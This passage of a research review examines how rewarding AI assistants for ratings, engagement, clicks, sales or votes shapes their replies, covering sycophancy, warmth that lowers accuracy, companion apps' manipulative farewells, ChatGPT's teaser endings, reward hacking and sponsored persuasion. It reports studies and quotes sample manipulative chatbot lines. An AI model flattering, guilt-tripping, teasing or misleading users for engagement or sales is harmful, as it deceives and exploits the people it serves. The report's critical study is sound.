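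The study used simulated users, so it can't show how many real people would reward dangerous encouragement. But it shows that a company can't assume other ratings will outweigh a rare kind of bad rating, because a model that can identify the users who give such ratings can treat those users differently.

### The cost of warmth

Meta's trained models became warmer and scored lower on helpfulness, but that experiment didn't separate warmth from the other things that earn heart reactions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) isolated warmth more cleanly in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing the content, and fine-tuned five models on the rewrites. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

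Although the training examples had changed only in style, the warm models made more mistakes. The chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models was 6.8 points for questions with no personal context, and it grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The warm models were also more likely to accept a false belief the user had stated.

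The researchers used the same fine-tuning method to make two of the models colder, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so general damage from fine-tuning doesn't explain the warmer models' errors. A likely explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to soften unwelcome facts, and a model that learns to write like them learns to do both.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train on ratings, but their experiment suggests that the warmth that ratings reward may come with less accurate answers. This matters most for people who are sad and perhaps most in need of a correct answer. The experiment also complicates Cheng and colleagues' finding that tone made no difference. That study changed the tone while keeping the advice fixed, but a developer who trains a model to be warmer can't be sure that its advice will stay the same.

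### False reassurance

False reassurance understates danger or the need to act, and it can do more harm than alarm, as in the case of the sudden, severe headache.

Ratings are a poor way to detect false reassurance. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a headache, and 10 of them need urgent care. An assistant that reassures everyone is right 990 times, and the other 10 people may also rate the reply well because nothing has gone wrong yet. Even if all 10 could change their ratings later, approval would fall by only one percentage point. An assistant that frightened everyone would needlessly upset 990 people immediately. Some might be grateful for its caution, but if most were annoyed, false alarms would lower ratings far more than false reassurance would.

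Williams and colleagues trained a model that left out the risks of harmful choices. When simulated shoppers rated advice as soon as they received it, a chatbot learned to tell them what they hoped to hear about televisions. In Meta's experiment, the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

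It is less clear what ratings reward when a user arrives frightened, because a warm assistant would soothe the user while an agreeable one would confirm the fear. In a suggestive result from Ibrahim and colleagues, the warm models made 12.1 percentage points more errors than the originals when users expressed an emotion along with a false belief. Their warmth evidently didn't stop them from going along with what an upset person believed. If a user believes that a safe medicine has poisoned them, for example, a warm and agreeable model might well make the fear worse.

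### Users or paid raters?

Meta had a serious reason for training on users' reactions. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow a company's guidelines, and their judgements may not match what ordinary users care about. For example, an annotator can check whether a reply to a grieving person follows the guidelines, but not whether it comforted them.

On this view, the helpfulness score in Meta's experiment may have fallen because the replies got worse or because annotators, whose preferences the score reflects, undervalue friendliness. The repeated goodbyes suggest that at least some replies got worse. Han and colleagues combined hearts with helpfulness and safety rewards during training, and they recommend separate checks, including for factual accuracy, before releasing a model.

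One reply to this argument is that users often can't tell whether an answer was good. For example, a user whose booking failed might give a thumbs-up because the assistant said it had succeeded. Paid raters can miss such errors too, but a company can give them the booking record and time to check it.

Williams and colleagues add that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages reveal a good deal about that user, so the model can learn what works on that kind of person. The difference is smaller when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because they also reveal things about themselves.

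Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may prefer an agreeable answer simply because they share the mistaken belief behind the question, which is most likely when they asked it themselves. The researchers therefore predict that training on people's ratings of answers to their own questions will produce more sycophancy than training on independent ratings. They haven't tested this, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures fit it fairly well. For mistaken moral and personal claims, real users in Chatbot Arena clearly favoured agreement, while the recruited raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured disagreement. The two groups also saw different questions and answers, so the way they rated may not explain the whole difference.

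Replacing users with other judges doesn't remove the problem. The crowdworkers in HH-RLHF also favoured agreement, and AI judges can too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade answers on values such as empathy and supportiveness. Training on those grades produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training on grades from criteria that played those values down. They deliberately chose values likely to have this effect and tested only one small model, so the result shows that the risk exists but not how large it usually is.

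## What do assistants learn from being rewarded for keeping people talking?

A company can see which replies keep a conversation going by checking whether users write back. This signal is far more plentiful than ratings such as hearts or thumbs, but the company can't tell from it whether someone left with the answer they wanted or left bored. Most of the evidence on what this signal rewards comes from companion apps, whose chatbots play friends, partners or fictional characters. That evidence suggests that it rewards teasers and clinging affection more than alarm.

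### Chai's experiment with conversation length

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early attempt to choose a chatbot's replies this way, on the companion app Chai. They collected 50 million partial conversations and labelled a reply as engaging if the user kept writing after it and as a failure if not. In some versions, the second-to-last reply also counted as a failure. They trained a reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot then drafted four replies to every message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest predicted score.

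The researchers also tried a label based on whether users pressed a button to reject a reply and ask for another. They gave separate groups of new users a chatbot that used one label, both or neither, and followed each group for 30 days. The table compares each version with the chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
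|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. Rewarding long conversations and rewarding return visits could therefore favour different replies, even in the same app.

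Irvine and colleagues did not measure tone or report counts of emotional words, flattery or teasers. They assumed that people who talk for longer find the replies captivating. Their experiment shows that a company can increase conversation length and retention by selecting replies, but it does not show what the selected replies had in common. The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with an X in place of several figures.

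When a user says goodbye, the labels count the reply "Sleep well" as a failure if the user then leaves, and "Wait, I have something to tell you" as a success if the user asks what. Chai's reward should therefore discourage farewells, whereas Meta's reward for hearts encouraged them and so cut some chats short.

Choosing among four drafts limits how much the tone can change. If one draft in ten is a teaser, at least one of the four will be a teaser about 34% of the time, so users can't see teasers more often than that. With 16 drafts, the limit rises to about 81%. Irvine and colleagues also tried 16 drafts, and conversations were 13.6% longer than with four. They saw the method as a step towards training the chatbot itself, which would remove the limit.

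### What companion apps write when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In three collections of chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, though more than half of the longest ones did.

The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a preset farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people read the app's reply and judged whether it used emotional manipulation to keep the user there. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in Flourish's replies. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

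Reports of this study give the overall share as either 37% or 43%. The 43% figure appears in the paper's abstract, but the results section gives 37.4%, and its counts for the five apps other than Flourish total 374 of 1,000 replies. Including Flourish would lower the share to 31%, so its exclusion can't explain the 43% figure, which may be left over from an earlier draft. In the announcement of a talk in April 2026, De Freitas gave the share as "over one-third" of replies, which fits 37.4%.

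### Which replies kept people talking

To find out whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. People could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

The table shows how many of the 1,000 audited replies used each tactic, and what people did in the experiment after receiving an example of it. Some audited replies used more than one tactic. Another 12 ignored the goodbye, a response the experiment did not test.

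| Tactic | Example | Replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving | "You're leaving already?" | 128 | 0.98 | 43 |
| Hurt at being left | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 79 | 0.93 | 42 |
| Demand for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 74 | 1.46 | 55 |
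| Teaser | "I want to say one more thing." | 58 | 3.60 | 98 |
| Refusal to let go | "No, you're not going." | 50 | 1.59 | 63 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a polite goodbye did, and the teaser worked best by far. The study's headline figure of up to 14 times more messages comes from comparing 3.60 messages after the teaser with 0.23 after a polite goodbye. The multiple is so large mainly because people hardly ever wrote again after a polite goodbye. In absolute terms, the teaser added a little over three messages and about 80 seconds.

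The teaser that De Freitas and colleagues call "fear of missing out" worked through curiosity rather than fear. Participants reported how curious, angry, guilty and pleased they felt when they read the reply, and the researchers estimated how much of the extra engagement each feeling explained. Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect, while guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, probably because they sent a quick retort and left.

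The conversations fit this account. The researchers read 250 in which the participant wrote back. Three-quarters of these people said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." Everyone in this sample who received the teaser showed curiosity, while a third of those the chatbot refused to let go reacted with hostility or discomfort. One reply was "Are you threatening me?"

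In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. It again made people more curious without making them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

The guilt result is less likely to apply outside the laboratory, because participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes earlier research by De Freitas in which about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may find "Please don't leave" much harder to ignore.

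The study is evidence that teasers and pressure through affection or guilt can prolong conversations. It didn't test whether alarm can, because none of the tactics overstates a danger to the user.

### The cost to the company

Longer conversations may not be worthwhile if they drive users away. De Freitas and colleagues asked another 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app, showed them one of the farewells and asked whether they would stop using the app. On a scale from 0 to 100, their intention to quit averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the hurt reply and 74 after the refusal to let go. The last two replies also made people more likely to criticize the app to others and to think its maker deserved to be sued.

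The teaser had no detectable downside. The intention to quit averaged 43, and none of the other measures differed reliably from those for the neutral goodbye. However, the neutral goodbye was the curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some people off and made the teaser look better by comparison. People were also reacting to a single imagined exchange, and a teaser at the end of every conversation for a month might annoy them much more.

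If real users behave as these people said they would, a reward for messages sent would encourage all five tactics, but a reward for retention would discourage the ones that sound hurt or controlling. Neither reward would discourage teasers, unless people tire of them with repetition.

### Did engagement training cause these replies?

All the companion apps except Flourish sold premium features, and some also showed ads, so they had a financial motive to keep people talking. But De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from optimizing for engagement, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning.

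Some of their results suggest that the apps were not heavily optimized for messages. Heavy optimization should have taught them to use the most effective tactic most often, but teasers, which gained the most messages, were among the less common tactics. The two most common, surprise and hurt, gained the fewest. These are laboratory results, and the pattern could be different among users who are attached to their companions.

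Chai also fits the theory poorly. Its developers were the only ones in the group who had published a method for selecting replies by conversation length, yet it had the lowest share of manipulative farewells apart from Flourish. The two studies are more than two years apart, and Chai may have changed its method in that time. Still, nobody could have predicted the apps' ranking from this history.

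Role-play is another possible explanation. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai let users talk to a wide range of characters, and the researchers picked popular ones. When a chatbot writes that it seizes the user's arm, the reply reads like a line from a romance or a thriller, and the model may have written it because the character is possessive. Chai's developers fine-tuned their 2023 chatbot on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it dull. Flourish is a wellness companion and doesn't play jealous lovers, so its clean record fits this explanation as well as the financial one.

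In other cases, a person probably chose the wording. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app called Cute AI that begs users to stay and shows them two buttons, one of which reads "still leave cruelly". Button labels are part of an app's interface, so a designer is a more likely source for that one than a reward signal.

### ChatGPT's teaser endings

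Teasers have also appeared in ChatGPT, a general assistant. On 7 March 2026, Reddit users compared answers that ended by hinting at something more. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reproduces several of them. An answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy hairstyle, ended by mentioning a mistake stylists make that "can completely ruin it". Another offered to reveal a "life changing hack". Some users complained that the promised information didn't exist or that ChatGPT never gave it.

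The haircut answer combines a teaser with alarm, because it warns of a disaster without saying how to avoid it. Naming the mistake would have made it a useful warning. The stakes are small for a haircut, but an answer about a headache could end the same way ("There's one symptom that changes everything") and leave the user frightened until they asked what the symptom was.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that a 16 March update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of ChatGPT's models, "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". The note gives no cause. Later entries, up to the end of May, don't mention teasers. A 28 May update to GPT-5.5 Instant was meant to make answers easier to read, with fewer that were too long or full of bullet points.

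MediaCat UK noted that the teasers increased around the release of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI promoted as better at long tasks. The site speculated that the teasers may have spread because people in tests replied to them more often. OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment.

The best evidence on the cause comes from a researcher's personal post, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*. The researcher asked several GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often drew teasers in ChatGPT, but did so directly, without a system prompt. None of the 450 answers contained a teaser, and neither did any of the 864 answers that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models gave to a wider set of questions. On the ChatGPT website, the teasers seemed to start in several models at once, and on 17 March the yard question no longer produced them. The researcher concluded that the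 teasers probably came from a change to ChatGPT's system prompt rather than from reinforcement learning.

That conclusion is plausible. OpenAI had used a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January, and retraining several models would not normally change them all on the same day. But the post relies on users' tweets to date the start of the problem. Even if the diagnosis is right, it doesn't explain why OpenAI changed the prompt. Staff could have chosen the new wording because it got more replies in an A/B test, or to make answers friendlier, without foreseeing the result. An update on 3 March was meant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" in conversation. That goal might have encouraged such endings, although the phrase could equally refer to refusals.

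Training may also have made the models easy to push in this direction. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini ended 71% of its answers by offering to do more, compared with 19% for GPT-5.3's chat model, 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Users could see what they would get from an offer such as "I can also write a shopping list", so these offers weren't teasers. But a model that already ends most answers with an offer may need only a slight change in its instructions to turn those offers into teasers.

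### Return visits in OpenAI's launch decisions

A teaser prompts another message immediately, but a user's decision to come back the next day depends more on their overall impression of the assistant. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that return visits helped the version called "HH" win OpenAI's tests. Its investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Times called the model "too eager to keep the conversation going" and over the top in validating users. The team responsible for tone had already objected to the model, so better monitoring of tone would not have been enough to stop the launch.

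The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalised and three of whom died, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but not how common it is or how much of it resulted from choosing models by how often users returned. Some of the problems began before HH, and the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update was also somewhat sycophantic.

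The pressure to increase ChatGPT use continued. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT head Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because of competition, and OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. People reportedly weren't forming enough of an emotional connection with GPT-5. A user-growth target gives staff a reason to prefer whichever version brings people back, even though it isn't a reward signal.

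OpenAI's later changes did not all make ChatGPT more emotional. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and less than three weeks later it made the same model's replies "more measured and grounded in tone". The reporting on HH is evidence that selecting for return visits can favour flattery and amplification, but it contains no sign that users came back because ChatGPT had alarmed them.

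### Do users notice, and do they mind?

Users could limit these tactics by leaving or complaining, but only if they recognise them. Dark patterns are designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, and chatbots can produce them in the wording of their replies. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven pairs of chatbot replies, each with one reply that contained a dark pattern and one that was neutral.

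Participants readily noticed replies that broke a strong social rule, pried into private matters, showed commercial bias or agreed without good reason. They often missed flattery, politeness and excessive length, which seemed to them like normal chatbot behaviour. Most resisted what they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some manipulative replies because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. The study is too small to show how common each reaction is. Dark patterns are also easier to spot when the two replies are seen together than in a normal conversation, so people probably miss more of them in practice.

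Teasers seem especially easy to miss. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are poor at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses them. His own data are a little less clear. When he and his co-authors asked directly, people rated the teaser as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to quit the app. Apparently, they could recognize the tactic when prompted and didn't much mind it.

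Teasers may work less well on users who recognise them. People who think they are being manipulated are less likely to keep talking out of curiosity, according to a summary of De Freitas's work by the HBS AI Institute. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may not help, though. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users already know this and respond socially anyway.

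Repetition probably makes teasers easier to recognise. ChatGPT's users identified the pattern themselves, and within two days of the first Reddit post they had written several guides to stopping it. Many of them had seen similar endings on answer after answer, whereas participants in the farewell experiments saw only one. People need less repetition to recognise clingy replies. After the first of those experiments, a participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's farewell on Reddit. Others who had taken part called theirs "possessive" and "whiny", and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

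## Does rewarding sales, advert clicks or votes produce false urgency?

Online shops often tell customers that only a few items are left or that an offer is about to end. If such messages sell more than calm ones, an assistant trained on purchases could learn to write them, even when they are false. Studies of shoppers suggest that urgency usually raises sales but also increases returns and reduces trust. Researchers have also trained language models to win clicks, sales and votes, but the two main experiments didn't measure urgency directly.

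### Urgency in online shops

Even true claims of scarcity can hurry people. *Disclosing Product Availability in Online Retail* analyses a year of sales at a site that sold discounted brands for short periods. The site showed a product's remaining stock only once it fell to five units. The researchers compared products that reached this point with similar ones that hadn't. Once the notice appeared, hourly sales rose by 13.6%, but customers became 17% more likely to return what they bought.

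Customers of this site returned only about 5% of their purchases, so the extra returns offset little of the increase in sales. For every 100 sales without the notice, the site would have made about 114 with it, and the number customers kept would have risen from about 95 to about 107. At a shop where customers return 30% of purchases, the same changes would raise the number kept only from 70 to about 74.

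The site didn't choose products for the notice at random, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched them. The notices were also true, so they weren't escalation in themselves, but the extra returns suggest they rushed some people into purchases they regretted. The researchers then designed a system that learns when to reveal low stock, and estimated that it would raise net sales by a further 0.44%. That system can only choose when to show a true stock figure, whereas a language model could make one up.

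NYU Stern's *Only One Left at this Price!* describes a randomized experiment in which Anindya Ghose and three co-authors showed different messages to nearly 6,000 customers of a large Asian fashion retailer. Some messages applied pressure ("Only x products left"), while others helped customers choose ("Check out the perfect size for you"). The pressure messages led to slightly more sales, but customers returned more of what they bought. Once returns were subtracted, the helpful messages led to just as many sales. Rewarding completed purchases would therefore favour pressure unless returns were subtracted.

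Qubit, a company that sells website personalization, published the average effects of website changes across many shops in 2017. According to Marketing Dive, low-stock messages produced a gain of 2.9% and time limits 1.5%. VentureBeat's *Analysis of 2 billion user stories explains how to compete with Amazon* (2017) reports that these gains are in revenue per visitor and that page redesigns added only 0.2%. The accounting firm PwC checked the data and method, but Qubit had an obvious interest in the result.

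Deadlines can also backfire. In an experiment described on an LSE blog, extending an offer from 4 seconds to 12 made people 13% more likely to choose it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals* describes people who received a short-lived pizza coupon and wondered whether the restaurant's ingredients were about to expire. Cait Lamberton, one of the researchers, said short sales can work when shoppers think the deadline is outside the retailer's control, as with Christmas or a birthday. An assistant may be better than a shop at finding such a deadline, because users tell it about their lives.

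Less is known about false urgency. In *The time is ticking*, Tiemessen defines a deceptive countdown timer as one that reaches zero without the deal expiring, and notes that only a few studies have tested how dark patterns like this affect shoppers.

How much training increases the use of a low-stock claim depends heavily on how much the claim raises sales. Suppose 10% of an assistant's sales messages claim that stock is low, and a developer rewards the logarithm of expected sales, with a KL penalty at β = 0.1. If the claim raises sales by 13.6%, as at the discount site, its predicted share of messages would grow to about 28%. If it raises them by 2.9%, Qubit's average, the share would reach only about 13%. Both figures assume that false claims sell as well as true ones and that the developer has enough purchases to detect the difference.

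### A model trained on ad clicks

Jiang and colleagues built AdLlama, a model for a tool that helps businesses write ads on Facebook. Meta trained it on clicks because there were too few purchases to train on. An advertiser types some text, and the model suggests other versions. The advertiser can edit these, ignore them or run up to five versions at once.

The researchers trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs of ads from advertisers' earlier tests. The ads in each pair had the same image, title and target audience, and differed only in their human-written main text. The model learned to score the text with the higher click-through rate higher, and on new pairs it did so about 57% of the time. This figure is probably low partly because of chance. An ad needed only 2,000 views to qualify, which at a 3% click rate means about 60 clicks, and chance could easily raise or lower that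 number by eight.

The researchers then trained the language model to raise this score, with the usual KL penalty and a second penalty for length, because the model otherwise tended to write overly long ads. Training could reliably raise the reward, but after a while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, a form of reward hacking. They therefore used a second reward model and a few human judgements to decide which version to keep.

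In a ten-week test in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received either AdLlama or the model it started from, which Meta had fine-tuned to imitate good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two more clicks per 1,000 views. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.03), and the true relative gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests that they liked what it wrote.

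Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases and other conversions. If 2% of the people who click buy something, an ad with 60 clicks will produce about one purchase, so a rival ad that produces two may not be any better. Using clicks solves this problem, but the model then learns nothing from what happens after the click. If a false deadline attracts clicks from people who leave without buying, or who buy and return the goods, the reward model will still score it highly.

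The experiment is good evidence that training on clicks can change a model's writing enough to affect real customers, but it doesn't show whether the ads became more urgent. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports any measure of emotional tone, urgency or purchases, so AdLlama may have won its extra clicks with false deadlines, clearer descriptions or something else. Advertisers could also reject suggestions that seemed too pushy, which may have limited any increase in urgency. An assistant's replies, by contrast, usually reach the user without anyone checking them first.

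### Models that compete for customers and votes

El and Zou measured how competition changed what models wrote, but not whether the writing became more urgent. They had two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

GPT-4o-mini played the audience of customers, voters and readers. As each of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, it compared two versions of a text, commented on them and chose a favourite. In one method, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the versions that most of the audience chose. In the other, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, to help it learn why a version had won.

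The paper's headline figures are relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in social media posts. The table instead gives the share of texts that GPT-4o judged to show each behaviour. Where there are two post-training figures, the first is for training on choices alone and the second is for training on choices and comments.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
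|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 30.0% / 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% / 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% / 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% / 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% | 1.7% / 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% / 1.4% |

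The 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing in the paper's summary is about three more pitches in every thousand. Training on choices alone also made Qwen misrepresent products more often without making its pitches noticeably more successful, so winning customers may not explain every increase.

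None of these measures tracks urgency. The disinformation measure checks whether a text contains a number that isn't in its source. For example, it flagged a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. A false claim that only two items were left should count as misrepresentation, but so would other false claims, such as an invented claim that a watch case was made of silicone.

Populist rhetoric comes closest to urgency. El and Zou looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which express anger and a need to act, though not necessarily by a deadline. In one example, the language moved much closer to alarm after training. The original statement called the candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the later version warned of an assault on it by the radical left.

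When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, populist rhetoric rose again for both models and both training methods. Disinformation in posts, by contrast, fell in three of the four cases. In these simulations, rewarding votes made language more heated fairly consistently, but the increases were only a few percentage points.

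El and Zou tested one of the trained models, Llama, on 38 people. They showed participants pairs of its pitches, one written before training on choices and comments and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the post-training pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. The result is slightly less certain than it looks because the researchers treated every choice as independent, although each person made about 24. Nobody spent any money, and the test didn't cover the campaign statements or the posts.

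The researchers point out that simulated customers may become more realistic as people let AI agents shop for them. A seller's model would then have to persuade another model, and what works on a model may differ from what works on a person.

### Assistants told to sell

An assistant's maker can instruct it to promote certain products without training it on sales. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American eBook readers were asked to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books sponsored, so people choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

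| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

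Putting sponsored books first in the chat had little effect, but telling the chatbot to persuade people had a very large one. Labels reduced the effect only slightly, and that reduction could be due to chance.

The researchers read samples of the conversations and listed eleven sales tactics, none of which involves a deadline or a shortage. Because they based the list on what the chatbots wrote, frequent false deadlines would probably have had their own category. But the chatbots had little opportunity to claim that time was short, because an eBook can't sell out and participants expected to receive the book for free. The result might be different for something that can sell out, such as hotel rooms.

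The chatbots did escalate in another way, by expressing unwarranted excitement rather than alarm. When they were free to persuade openly, they used superlatives, emotional language or commands that made a book sound better than its catalogue entry justified. They did this 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. This language was so common that the researchers couldn't tell whether it helped to sell the books.

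The tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book made the alternatives look worse. The chatbots added caveats and warnings to other books or described them perfunctorily. These warnings were the closest thing to alarm in the experiment. They do little harm when the product is a novel, but an assistant that sold medicines this way might frighten someone away from a cheaper drug that would suit them better. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so the experiment can't prove that the warnings led people to choose the sponsored books.

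Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about as many kept it after using a persuasive chatbot as after an ordinary search. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the chatbot groups but barely changed in the search group. A reward based on the original choice would not reflect this loss of trust.

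These chatbots followed an instruction to sell, but nobody trained them on the results. The experiment shows which tactics existing models already use, and so which ones a sales reward could reinforce. If a developer rewarded them in training for selling sponsored books, they might well learn to disparage the alternatives before learning to invent deadlines.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave when a user's interests conflict with a sponsor's. Library Journal infoDOCKET reproduces some of their figures. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. GPT 5.1 brought up sponsored options in a way that disrupted a purchase in 94%, and Qwen 3 Next concealed unfavourable prices in 24%. These behaviours work against the user, but they don't require emotional language.

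Users may be able to resist this kind of selling. In a test of twelve models described in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short user request for a table removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model, except when the products were themselves harmful. A table also leaves little room for superlatives and vague warnings.

### Ads beside the answer and rewards for the sale

Showing ads below an assistant's answers is different from rewarding the assistant for sales. Suppose a clinic wants to sell brain scans to the person with the ordinary headache. If it buys an ad, the ad might read "Don't wait until it's too late", but the answer would still suggest water and rest. If the assistant's maker instead rewarded it for bookings during training, the answer itself could change, because "This could be a brain bleed" would probably sell more scans than advice to drink water and rest.

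Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that keeping ads separate from answers, as OpenAI promises to do, makes a real difference to how a chatbot describes products. When the chatbot only placed sponsored books first, it described them in much the same language as the others, but its language changed when it had a reason to sell.

Researchers are also developing ads that form part of the answer. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing a model to include ads lowered its performance on some tests by only about 2%. *AdSteer* (2026) describes a method for working a sponsored product naturally into a reply by adjusting the probabilities of the next words as the model writes. In principle, a company could tune such a system to use whatever wording sold best. If that wording created false urgency, it would appear as part of the assistant's own answer.

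Some designs try to protect the user. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes an auction in which advertisers pay to make their brand more prominent in an answer. The auction maximizes a combination of the platform's revenue and a measure of user benefit, so promotion that damages the answer costs more or loses the auction. This would restrain false urgency only if the measure of user benefit fell when an answer became too pressing. A measure based on fluency or relevance might not fall.

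Conversion can also mean getting someone to pay for the assistant itself. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues studied people who said they were in romantic relationships with AI. Some said their chatbots started arguments by accusing them of being interested in someone else or of not really being in love. One explained that "when we argue, the free conversation limit gets used up really quickly", after which they had to pay to continue. A quarrel with a partner is a strong reason to pay immediately, so it can create urgency even if the chatbot never mentions a deadline.

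These are users' accounts, and they don't show that any company trained its chatbot to start arguments. As with the clingy farewells in companion apps, the chatbot may have been playing a jealous character. Rewarding subscriptions might encourage flattery and affection as readily as conflict. Hiniker and colleagues quote a user who complained that ChatGPT was seducing them into resubscribing.

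## Does alarm persuade people, and does the effect last?

An assistant rewarded for selling brain scans will learn to frighten people only if fear sells better than other approaches. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s and found them moderately persuasive. But recent experiments with chatbots suggest that a reward for changing people's minds would favour large numbers of factual claims more than alarm.

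### How well frightening messages work

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a danger to make people act to avoid it. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined results from 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, to compare people who received a fear appeal with those who received a milder message or none. The fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one was more persuaded than about 61% of those who didn't. The effect depended a good deal on the message.

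| Kind of fear appeal | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Assured people that they could act, or that acting would work | 0.43 |
| Gave no such assurance | 0.21 |
| Asked for a single act, such as a vaccination | 0.43 |
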